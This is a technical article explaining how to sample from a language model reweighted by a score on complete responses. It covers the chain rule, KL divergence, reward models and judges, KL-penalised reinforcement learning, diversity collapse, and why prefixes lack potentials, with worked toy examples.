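# Sampling from a language model reweighted by a score on the whole response

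## How a language model assigns a probability to a whole response

A language model is a computer program that produces text in small pieces. It picks each piece at random, with probabilities that depend on everything before it, and these probabilities together determine the probability of every whole text it could produce. Users often care about a property of the finished text, such as whether a proof is valid, a piece of code works, or a reply is free of insults. Sampling from a reweighted language model means trying to draw whole texts at random, with each text's original probability raised or lowered in exact proportion to its score for such a property. This is harder than sampling without reweighting, where computing the probability of a whole text and drawing a text with that probability each take about as much computation as running the model once per piece.

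### Tokens, prompts and the end of a response

The pieces are tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and a few control symbols, all from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give a small example in *Large Language Models*, an account for mathematicians. In the string abcababc, the most frequent pair is ab, so d replaces it, giving dcddc. Then e replaces dc, giving ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, and the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five. For English text, they put the size of the resulting vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, with the most common words as single tokens.

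A user supplies a prompt, such as a question, and the model continues it. The prompt stays fixed while the model generates, so every probability below is conditional on the prompt, which the notation omits.

The end-of-sequence token marks the end of the text. A response, written y, is a complete sequence of tokens that ends with this token. A prefix is any beginning of a response, including the empty one. For example, "The answer is 12" followed by the end-of-sequence token is a response, but without that token it is a prefix, which the model might continue with "if x is positive".

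### The chain rule

At each step, the model's neural network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, including the end token. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities are always positive and add up to one. One evaluation of the network therefore gives the probability of every possible next token, and the only sum required is over the vocabulary.

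The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. If y consists of the tokens y1 to yn and then the end token, the chain rule of probability gives

p0(y) = p0(y1) × p0(y2 | y1) × … × p0(yn | y1, …, yn−1) × p0(end | y1, …, yn)

where the vertical bar stands for "given" and p0 is the base model, the language model without any modification. The last factor is easy to forget. Without it the product is the probability that a response begins with these tokens, which is at least as large as the probability that it consists of them and stops.

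These products become tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, even though no token in it was unlikely. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, and people usually compare responses by the ratio of their probabilities.

The chain rule lets a language model compute the probability of a whole response without summing over all responses. The probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one at every step, so the probabilities of whole responses also sum to one. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a 100-token sequence takes 100 evaluations of the network, each with 10,000 numbers to sum, or a million numbers in all. If a program instead gave each complete response an arbitrary positive score, turning the scores into probabilities would require dividing by their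 total over all responses. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, far too many to list.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of a prefix as the sum of the probabilities of all responses that extend it. This sum has infinitely many terms, but it equals the product of the next-token probabilities up to the end of the prefix, because the probabilities of all continuations, given the prefix, add up to one.

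That argument assumes that generation ends with probability one. Next-token probabilities that sum to one at each step do not guarantee this. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give a counterexample with two letters. At the start and after every a, their model writes another a with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes b. After a b, it can only write b again, so it never stops. The finite texts have probabilities 0.1, 0.07, 0.049 and so on, which sum to one third. The remaining two thirds of the probability belongs to texts that never end. Even a positive chance of stopping at every step is not enough. In another of their examples, that chance shrinks so fast as the text grows that only about 70 per cent of the probability belongs to finite texts. However, Du and colleagues also prove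 that language models built on the Transformer, the dominant network architecture, always end with probability one.

### A model with four responses

In a toy model, the prompt is a problem with two possible approaches, A and B. The first token determines the approach, which is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The second token determines whether the response ends well or badly, and the end token then follows with certainty. The model usually takes approach A, even though the response ends well with probability only 0.1 after A, compared with 0.9 after B.

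| Response | First token | Second token | Probability of the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| A, bad | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| B, good | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| B, bad | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The four probabilities sum to one. The probabilities of the two responses that begin with A sum to 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.8, which is the probability of the prefix A. The base model's response ends well with probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26.

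### Sampling from left to right

To sample a response, a program draws the first token from the first set of probabilities, appends it to the prompt, runs the network again, draws the second token, and continues until it draws the end token. In the toy model, it might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if the number is below 0.8. After choosing A, it would draw a second number and choose the good ending if that number is below 0.1, and otherwise the bad one. A thousand runs should give about 80 responses of "A, good", 720 of "A, bad", 180 of "B, good" and 20 of "B, bad".

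This procedure is exact, as Baptista and colleagues point out. The probability that it produces a particular response y is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices, which is p0(y) by the chain rule. The program never looks ahead, discards nothing and never returns to an earlier token. Obtaining p0(y) for the sampled response takes almost no extra computation, because the program has already computed all the factors.

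Choosing one token at a time is exact for sampling a response at random, but it can fail to find the single most probable response. Greedy decoding attempts the second task by taking the most probable token at every step. In the toy model it succeeds, choosing A and then the bad ending, which together have probability 0.72. But suppose a first token X has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while a first token Y has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding picks X and ends at a response with probability 0.06, missing the response that starts with Y, which has probability 0.4. An exhaustive search would find that response, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the response.

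Practical systems also limit the length of a response. Generation usually runs until the end token appears or the text reaches a maximum number of tokens (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*). A text that hits the limit is, strictly speaking, still a prefix, but one can treat the limit as a forced ending, which keeps the set of responses finite. Baptista and colleagues build a maximum length into their formalism.

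### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Some methods only approximate a distribution, and there are two standard measures of their error. Both compare two distributions. As the second distribution, let q be a model that gives A and B probability 0.5 each and then continues exactly as the base model does. Under q, the four responses have probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, in the order of the table.

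Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all responses, which here is (0.03 + 0.27 + 0.27 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.30. The event "the response begins with A" has this gap, with probability 0.8 under p0 and 0.5 under q. The share of good endings differs by less, at 0.26 under p0 and 0.50 under q, a gap of 0.24. Total variation runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that have no response in common. It also determines how well an observer can guess which distribution produced a response. If p0 and q are equally likely to be the source, the best strategy is to guess p0 after an A and q after a B. This is right 65 per cent of the time, which is one half plus half the total variation.

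The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences. It is the average, over responses drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Both responses that begin with A have a ratio of 1.6, with natural logarithm 0.470, and both that begin with B have a ratio of 0.4, with logarithm −0.916. The KL divergence of p0 from q is therefore 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916, or about 0.193. It is zero only for identical distributions, and it depends on the order, since putting q first gives about 0.223. It has no upper limit and is infinite if the second distribution gives probability zero to a response that the first can produce, even when the total variation is small.

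Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This bound is Pinsker's inequality, one of the standard tools in *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018). In the example, the bound is 0.31, just above the true value of 0.30.

KL divergence also suits language models because it follows the chain rule. The divergence between two models over whole responses is the sum of the average divergences between their next-token distributions at each step. In the example, the first step contributes 0.193 and the second contributes nothing, because q has the same next-token distributions as p0 after the first token.

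For real models, the sum over all responses has too many terms to compute, and *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) examines how to estimate it from samples. The simple method draws responses from the first model and averages the logarithms of the ratios. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. In the toy model, an estimate from five samples is negative if two or more of them begin with B, which happens about 26 per cent of the time. At each step, Amini and colleagues replace the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions. Every sample in the toy model then gives 0.193.

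They give a proof that their estimator never has higher variance than the simple one. Re and colleagues dispute this with a counterexample, but the same kind of estimator reduced the variance in every configuration of their own experiments on divergences and related losses. The estimator therefore seems to have a reliable advantage in practice, even though the guarantee is in doubt.

### Judges of finished text

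The score we later combine with p0 comes from a judge, a procedure that takes a finished text and returns a verdict or a number. In the toy model, the judge separates "good" from "bad". There are four common kinds of judge.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. Unit tests are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, so code that fails only on other inputs still passes. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on human-labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to count as insulting or hateful. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences, typically people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. It returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people would probably favour.

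Talwar and colleagues distinguish between rewards that a program can compute by checking the output against a known answer or a test suite, and rewards from a learned model or human judgement. The difference affects how far one can trust a high score. A proof checker can be wrong about a formal proof only if the checker has a bug, whereas a reward model "approximates human preferences", as Baptista and colleagues put it, and can fail on texts unlike those in its training data.

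A judge can also give high scores to undesirable text. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) lists indicators of bad behaviour alongside human preference models and verifiers of reasoning. Developers use these indicators in automated red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful outputs.

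## The target distribution: the base model reweighted by a potential

A potential, written φ(y), is the number a judge gives to a complete response. It can be zero but never negative. Multiplying the base model's probability of each response by its potential raises some probabilities and lowers others. The products no longer sum to one, so the definition divides each by their total:

π(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of p0(y) φ(y) over all responses y

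Here π is the target distribution that a sampler should draw from, and Z is the normalising constant. Z is also the average potential of a response from the base model, since the sum weights each potential by the probability of its response. π is defined only if Z is positive and finite. For Z to be positive, at least one response that the base model can write must have a positive potential. An upper limit on φ keeps Z finite.

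A hard potential takes only the values 0 and 1, such as the pass/fail output of a proof checker. Any other potential is soft. The table applies one potential of each kind to the toy model with four responses.

| Response | Base model | Hard potential | Hard target | Soft potential | Base × soft | Soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.08 | 1 | 0.308 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.234 |
| A, bad | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.234 |
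| B, good | 0.18 | 1 | 0.692 | 9 | 1.62 | 0.526 |
| B, bad | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

For the hard potential, Z is the base model's chance of a good ending, 0.26. For the soft potential, Z = 3.08, and a good ending has probability (0.72 + 1.62) / 3.08 = 0.760 under the target. Both potentials depend only on the ending, but reweighting also changes the probability of the first token. Responses begin with A 80 per cent of the time under the base model, 47 per cent under the soft target and 31 per cent under the hard target.

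Only the ratios between potentials affect the target. Changing the scores from 9 and 1 to 90 and 10 would multiply Z by ten and leave the target unchanged. Z also cancels when comparing two responses, so computing their relative probability under the target takes one evaluation of each. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, point out that this helps little with sampling. Computing the probability of a single response requires Z, and knowing Z does not provide a way to draw a response.

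### Conditioning on a favourable verdict

Suppose that all potentials lie between 0 and 1, and that a judge accepts a response y with probability φ(y). The base model writes a response, and the judge accepts it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the response was y:

P(y given acceptance) = p0(y) × φ(y) / P(acceptance)

The overall probability of acceptance is Z, the average of φ over the base model's responses. The right-hand side is therefore π(y), and the target is the base model conditioned on acceptance. For a hard potential, the judge's decision is deterministic, so conditioning removes the responses with potential 0 and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

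A potential with values above 1 must also be divided by its maximum. In the toy model, the judge would then accept every good ending and one in nine bad endings. The probability of acceptance is 0.26 + 0.74/9 = 0.342, and the share of good endings among accepted responses is 0.26/0.342, again 0.760.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, extend this reading to rewards. They treat the base model as a prior (what one believes before seeing evidence) and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. The algebra is the same for a proof checker and a learned reward, but only the proof checker supplies an actual event as evidence, since the proof either passed or failed. Calling a learned reward evidence is closer to an analogy, because nobody observes an acceptance and the scale of the reward is a free choice.

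### Maximising reward with a penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making actions with higher rewards more probable. For a language model, one can treat the whole response y as the action and give it a reward r(y), which can be any real number. If training maximises only the average reward, and one response has the highest reward, the best possible model writes that response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that a better reward would not prevent this, since even a perfect measure of human preferences would lead to a model that produces only one text. They concede that in translation or summarisation a user may want only the best output, though a full distribution still carries information about uncertainty.

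If several responses share the highest reward, more than one system maximizes the average reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies this for rewards of 0 and 1. In the toy model, the average reward is 1 for a system that always writes "A, good", for one that always writes "B, good", and for any mixture of the two.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For any distribution q over responses, the penalised objective is

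J(q) = (average of r under q) − β KL(q, p0)

where KL(q, p0) is the KL divergence with the average over responses from q, and β > 0 sets the size of the penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model supplies r, commonly uses this objective.

The distribution with the highest J is the target for the potential φ = exp(r/β). To see why, take the logarithm of that target, which is log π(y) = log p0(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, and insert it into the divergence of q from π:

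KL(q, π) = KL(q, p0) − (average of r under q)/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q, π)

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence is zero if q equals π and positive otherwise, so π is the unique maximiser and the maximum is β log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and describes it as mathematically identical to the one behind variational inference, which approximates one distribution by adjusting another until their KL divergence is small.

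In the toy model, let a good ending have reward 1 and a bad one reward 0. The soft potential, which is 9 for a good ending and 1 for a bad one, then corresponds to exp(1/β) = 9, or β = 0.455. At this β the base model has J = 0.26, because it has no penalty and produces a good ending 26 per cent of the time. The soft target has an average reward of 0.760 and a penalty of 0.248, so J = 0.512, which agrees with β log 3.08. The hard target has an average reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.613, so J = 0.387. A model that always writes "B, good" has J = 0.220, which is lower than the base model's.

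By the same identity, the J of a trained model q is below the maximum by exactly β KL(q, π). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) both state this result. Training with a KL penalty is therefore an attempt to turn the network into a sampler for π. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and draw from π when generating, for example by discarding unacceptable responses and trying again.

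Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate problems. A target may represent people's preferences badly, or a training run may miss a sensible target. They also claim that KL-penalised training succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. They argue that reward maximisation without the divergence degenerates, while methods that minimise a different divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. This claim rests on how the methods perform, since the identity alone does not settle it. They acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in one set of experiments, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

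### The closest distribution with a required average

Khalifa and colleagues start from a requirement instead of a reward and reach the same kind of target. In their example, every text should be about sports and half of the texts should mention a female character. The second condition applies to the average over everything the model writes, so no judge can check it on a single text. Of the many distributions that meet both conditions, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

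For one score r with required average m, the answer has the potential exp(λr), where the weight λ is chosen so that the target's average of r equals m. The proof is short. Let π be this target and let q be any other distribution with average m. The formula for log π gives

KL(q, p0) = KL(q, π) + λm − log Z

Putting π in place of q gives KL(π, p0) = λm − log Z. Hence

KL(q, p0) = KL(q, π) + KL(π, p0)

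The term KL(q, π) is positive, so q is further from the base model than π is. Khalifa and colleagues call this equation the Pythagorean identity because the divergences add like the squares of the sides of a right-angled triangle. With several scores, each has its own weight, and the potential is the exponential of the weighted sum. Khalifa and colleagues find the weights by drawing a batch of texts from the base model and adjusting the weights until the reweighted average scores match the required ones.

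We can check this in the toy model. The soft target ends well with probability 0.760 and has a divergence of 0.54 from the base model. Another distribution reaches the same probability by leaving "A, good" at 0.08, raising only "B, good", and shrinking the bad endings in proportion, but its divergence is 0.63.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman gives the weight explicitly. If the base model succeeds with probability s and the requirement is m, then

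λ = log(m / (1 − m)) + log((1 − s) / s)

and β is 1/λ. A success rate of 90 per cent in the toy model needs a potential of about 25.6 for good endings, against 1 for bad ones. The β for a given goal depends heavily on the starting point. To reach 90 per cent, Dymetman calculates a β of 0.23 for a base model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time and 0.45 for one that succeeds half the time. A base model already at 90 per cent needs an infinite β, meaning no reweighting at all. He therefore considers the success rate a more meaningful setting than β, although using it requires an estimate of s.

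If the base model can write unacceptable responses, no finite weight eliminates them entirely, but the hard target does. Dymetman characterises the hard target as the distribution closest to the base model among those that produce only acceptable responses. Its divergence from the base model is −log Z, which is 1.35 in the toy model. Always writing "B, good" also produces only acceptable responses, but its divergence is 1.71.

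### What the potential can change

Dividing the target probability of one response by that of another gives

π(y1) / π(y2) = p0(y1) / p0(y2) × φ(y1) / φ(y2)

Two responses with the same potential keep the same relative odds as in the base model. For example, the odds of "A, good" to "B, good" are 4 to 9 in the base model, the hard target and the soft target. A hard potential gives all acceptable responses the same value, so a fluent proof stays more likely than an equally acceptable clumsy one if the base model writes the fluent one more often.

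A response with base probability zero also has target probability zero, whatever its potential. Zero probabilities are rare unless the developer cuts off improbable tokens, because a softmax never assigns a token exactly zero probability. In practice, the limit is that a good response can remain very improbable. A hard potential multiplies the probability of every acceptable response by the same factor, 1/Z, so an excellent solution that is a millionth as probable as a dull one before the reweighting is still a millionth as probable afterwards.

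That factor differs between prompts because each prompt has its own Z, as Zhao and colleagues note. In the toy model, the hard target makes good responses 3.8 times as probable. For a more difficult prompt with a base success rate of 1 per cent, it makes them 100 times as probable. The soft potential of 9 and 1 raises the success rate from 26 to 76 per cent in the toy model, but only from 1 to about 8 per cent on the more difficult prompt. With a fixed β, a given difference in reward always multiplies the odds by the same amount, but this does not guarantee any particular quality.

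With φ = exp(r/β), a very large β makes all potentials nearly equal, and the target approaches the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, the target approaches the base model restricted to its highest-reward responses, with their relative odds intact. In the toy model the probability of a good ending is 0.489 at β = 1, 0.981 at β = 0.2 and 0.9999 at β = 0.1. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *SMCEvolve*, use the same range to search for computer programs, beginning near the language model's own distribution and increasing the weight on the reward step by step. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.)

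Dymetman proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the soft target converges to the hard one in total variation. KL(hard ‖ soft) also goes to zero, but KL(soft ‖ hard) is infinite for every positive β, because the soft target always gives some probability to responses that the hard target excludes. For the same reason, a network that gives every response a positive probability cannot be trained by minimising KL(network ‖ hard).

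Between the extremes, β sets how much reward makes up for a low base probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two outputs, one with reward 0.75 and base log-probability −4.05, the other with reward 1.0 and base log-probability −5.95. They are equally probable under the target when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the paper's simulation, the trained model gave more probability to the output with the higher base probability at β = 0.15, and to the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

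### Origins

Khalifa and colleagues present their choice of the closest distribution as a generalisation of the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes formulated in 1957. That principle selects the least specific distribution with the required averages, which is the closest one when the base distribution is uniform.

Around 2001, Ronald Rosenfeld, Stanley Chen and Xiaojin Zhu applied the idea to language in their whole-sentence exponential models. They took a conventional model that predicts each word from the preceding ones and multiplied its probability for a sentence by the exponential of a weighted sum of features of the whole sentence. This allowed them to include properties that are hard to express word by word, but it required a normalising constant over all sentences. In 2020, Yuntian Deng and colleagues revived the form as residual energy-based models, in which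 a neural network corrects a neural language model to make the combined model fit human text better.

Later the same year, Khalifa and colleagues used the product to control what a model writes. They kept GPT-2 as the base, derived the target from the requirements, and trained a second model to imitate it. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues used Bayesian inference to make the connection to KL-penalised reinforcement learning explicit. The 2024 formulation by Zhao and colleagues allows any potential on the full sequence, so tasks as different as red-teaming and filling in missing text are instances of one sampling problem. Rohatgi and colleagues call the potential a tilt function and the sampling problem test-time alignment.

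### The diversity objection

Models trained with automatically checked rewards often become less varied. Dymetman cites several studies in which such training made a single attempt more likely to succeed but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, sometimes below the base model's. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that in common settings the target distribution itself has little diversity, so even perfect training or an exact sampler would produce the same few responses.

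Their argument follows from the odds between two responses under the target, which are exp((r1 − r2)/β) when the responses have equal base probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as probable. Few reward models are precise enough for a difference of 0.1 to justify odds that large.

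If two responses have equal rewards, their odds under the target are the same as under the base model, at every β. Suppose all correct answers to a mathematics problem have reward 1. If the base model writes one kind of correct solution a thousand times as often as another, that kind is also a thousand times as likely under the target. Weakening the penalty shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones but doesn't change the ratio between the two kinds of correct solution.

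The objection is therefore strongest when β is small compared with differences in reward among acceptable responses, or when the base model already concentrates on one of them. It is much weaker for a hard potential on a base model with many comparably likely solutions, because the hard target keeps that variety. Whether "little diversity" is the right complaint also depends on the standard. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal if all high-reward responses have high probability, a standard the base model itself may not meet.

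*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof shows that if the base model gives every output a positive probability, so does the optimum of the penalised objective. The proof is correct, but a response can have positive probability and still be 10⁴³ times less likely than another, so no user will ever see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the average reward itself and says the KL term counteracts it but needs careful tuning. This fits the formula for unequal rewards, where β determines how concentrated the distribution becomes.

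The effects of the target and of training are harder to separate in experiments than in the formulas. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the target keeps the base model's odds between the two numbers, so 1 remains more probable. The runs that ended with 2 therefore did not match the target, and at least some of the collapse came from training.

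Dymetman shows how that can happen with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. He trained a model that chooses the last token by looking only at the middle one, so it cannot represent the hard target. At β = 0.2, the model put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on a single sequence. The hard target gives about 49 per cent to the six valid sequences that use two different tokens. For very small β, the trained model's total variation distance from the hard target was about 0.67, although a model with the same restriction could have come within about 0.37. Even without the restriction, gradient training from the base model still collapsed for small β. Dymetman presents this as an illustration, not a guarantee about large models, but it shows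 that a collapsed model is weak evidence that the target has collapsed.

Where the target is at fault, changing the potential is the direct remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold for good responses and a common good response z as an anchor. They then replace the reward of every response y above the threshold by

r(z) + β (log p0(z) − log p0(y))

The second term cancels the base model's preference, so all responses above the threshold become equally probable. In the toy model, with "B, good" as the anchor, the potential of "A, good" rises from 9 to 20.25. The two good responses then each have probability 0.407. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with this reward learned to produce both numbers almost equally often.

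On open-ended questions the gain was smaller and depended on the measure. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 4.01 for the base model to between 4.14 and 4.62, while two standard training methods gave 3.96 and 3.88. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not rise above the base model's level. The modified target also lacks the original's protection against rambling or eccentric texts. A judge that checks only the final answer accepts many such texts, and the modified target makes each of them as probable as a clear solution.

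## Why the potential is defined only on complete responses

The target distribution uses only the potentials of complete responses, but a language model chooses each token based on a prefix. Steering those choices would be easy if the prefix had a potential too. The usual argument that a prefix has no potential is as follows.

1. The judged property belongs to finished text. A proof checker, a test suite or a reward model gives its verdict on a whole response.
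2. Later tokens can create or destroy the property.
3. The potential alone therefore gives a prefix no definite score, and any number attached to a prefix is a forecast about its continuations.

In the toy model with four responses, the soft potential is 9 for a good ending and 1 for a bad one. Prefixes A and B can each lead to either ending, so φ does not distinguish between them. They differ because the base model ends well with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, and the judge does not supply these probabilities.

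The same reasoning works for any prefix. If all the responses that extend it have the same potential, the prefix determines the score. If their potentials differ, φ gives no rule for reducing them to one number. One could take the largest, the smallest or an average, and an average needs a probability for each continuation. The expected future potential V, which the next section derives, takes these probabilities from the base model. Zhao and colleagues call the target "non-causal" because the correct probability of an early token depends on a score that is defined only for the complete response.

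The argument is sound wherever its second premise holds, but that premise fails for some judges and some prefixes.

### Four situations behind one phrase

The phrase "only on full sequences" covers several situations that call for different treatment.

Sometimes the judge cannot process a prefix. A C compiler needs the whole file, and half a program usually has unclosed brackets, so it does not compile and the tests have nothing to run. If such prefixes were given potential 0, nearly every beginning of a working program would have potential 0, even though the finished program has potential 1.

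When φ is a neural network, by contrast, it can be computed on any string of tokens, including a prefix, but its score for a prefix can be misleading. A toxicity classifier, for example, returns a number for half a sentence just as it does for a whole one, and nothing in the output shows that the sentence was incomplete.

In other cases, the prefix already determines the potential of the complete response. If a judge rejects every text that contains a certain word, every completion of a prefix containing that word has potential 0, so the prefix can be scored 0 without predicting how the response will continue.

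Finally, a potential can be a product of factors, one per token, each computable as soon as its token appears, such as a potential that halves with every exclamation mark. After three exclamation marks the running product is 1/8, which is a natural score for the prefix but leaves out the factors for later tokens. The toy model's soft potential is also such a product, with a first factor of 1 for both A and B and a second factor of 9 or 1. The running product after the first token is 1 for both, yet the target lowers the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.47. Any potential can be written as a product by setting every factor except the last to 1, so splitting it helps only if the early factors carry information. Zhao and colleagues accordingly distinguish targets with information at each token, or a few tokens ahead, from targets with only a terminal potential.

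### What a prefix settles in six examples

| Finished text and its judge | What a prefix can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in ordinary language; the final argument must be correct | Usually nothing | Whether the text retracts its errors or adds new ones |
| Formal proof; every step must be valid and no goal may remain | Rejection, after an invalid step | Whether the remaining goals have a proof |
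| Sentence; a classifier scores its toxicity | Usually nothing | Whether a negation, a quotation or an insult follows |
| Program that cannot run until finished; it must pass its tests | Usually nothing that the tests can detect | Whether the finished program passes |
| Text that must not contain a banned word | Rejection, once the word is there | Whether the word appears later |
| String of 20 bits; the number of ones must be even | Nothing | The verdict, until the last bit |

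Whether an error guarantees rejection depends on the judge. Suppose a proof in ordinary language claims that n is divisible by 4 whenever n² is even. A few lines later, it withdraws the claim because n = 2 is a counterexample, and continues with the weaker fact that n is even, which is all it needs. A judge that assesses the argument as it stands at the end accepts this proof. A stricter judge that rejects any text containing a false statement would reject it as soon as the error appeared.

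A formal proof cannot retract a step in this way. If a step breaks the rules, the checker rejects every file that contains it. But valid steps don't guarantee that the proof can be finished. For example, a proof that 3 is even or 3 is odd may start by choosing to prove that 3 is even. The checker accepts this step, but the remaining goal has no proof.

A few more words can change whether a sentence counts as toxic, in either direction. "People like you are worthless" looks like an insult, but if the sentence continues "is what the bully told her, and nobody believed him", it only reports an insult. "She is a wonderful driver" is a compliment, but adding "for someone with no brain" makes it an insult.

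The banned word is the clearest exception to the second premise, because a prefix that contains it can determine the verdict. If the word is "hell", however, a prefix ending in "hell" may continue as "hello", so the verdict is determined only once the next character shows that the word has ended. A prefix without the word doesn't determine the verdict. If each further token has a 1 per cent chance of completing the word, a clean prefix with 100 tokens to go has only a 37 per cent chance of staying clean.

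Parity is the opposite extreme. A response succeeds if it has an even number of ones. If the model chooses each of the 20 bits by tossing a fair coin, the chance of success stays at exactly one half until the last bit determines the outcome.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, study an idealised test that a prefix passes exactly when at least one continuation would satisfy the judge. In the parity example every proper prefix passes, so the test excludes nothing before the last bit. In other tasks it excludes many prefixes. If the only acceptable string is 20 zeros, for example, any prefix containing a 1 fails. A program that draws random bits and judges only finished strings then needs about 21 million bits on average, while one that tests after every bit and redraws any bit that fails needs 40.

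A prefix can also determine whether the full response will succeed, even when finding this out takes a lot of computation. Botta and colleagues use the knapsack problem, in which each bit records whether to take an item and the weights of the chosen items must add up to a given total. Suppose the weights are 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the total is 13. Taking the first item leaves 10 to make from 5, 8 and 9, which is impossible, so no completion of the prefix 1 works. The prefix 0 can still succeed, with 5 and 8. Checking a finished string only requires adding the chosen weights, but checking a prefix requires solving the rest of the problem. A fast test for prefixes would let us build a solution bit by bit, with at most two tests per bit, and no known algorithm solves the knapsack problem quickly on all instances.

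### Reward models applied to unfinished responses

Reward models do return numbers on prefixes. Most are language models with an extra output at every token. Developers normally read this output only at the end token, but they could read it earlier.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that ordinary training does not determine what these earlier numbers are. The training data consist of pairs of finished responses, with one marked as preferred. Training maximises the average of

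log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Only the rewards of finished responses enter this formula, so two reward models that agree on all finished responses fit the data equally well, even if they differ on prefixes. The reward of a prefix can therefore be any number. For example, a reward model could return 0 on every prefix and the proper score on the finished response.

ARGS, a method that Khanov and colleagues published in 2024, would fail with such a reward model. For each candidate next token, ARGS adds a multiple of the extended prefix's reward to the base model's log-probability. With the reward model from the example, the added term is 0 until the last token, so the base model writes almost the whole response without guidance.

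The theorem establishes what training permits, which may differ from what training produces. The same network computes the reward at every position, so what it learned from complete responses might carry over to partial ones. Several experiments bear on whether this happens.

*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests a standard reward model on shortened responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues with pairs of responses, one marked as preferred. When both responses were cut to the same length, the model scored the preferred one higher in 57 per cent of cases at 5 tokens and 60 per cent at 50 tokens. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

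These figures are low, but 100 per cent is the wrong standard. Xie and colleagues require "score consistency", which means that if one finished response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. In the toy model, A must score at least as high as B because "A, good" beats "B, bad", and B must score at least as high as A because "B, good" beats "A, bad". The two prefixes must therefore have the same score, although one leads to a good ending nine times as often as the other. A low agreement rate can therefore mean either that the reward model scores prefixes badly or that the prefixes contain little information.

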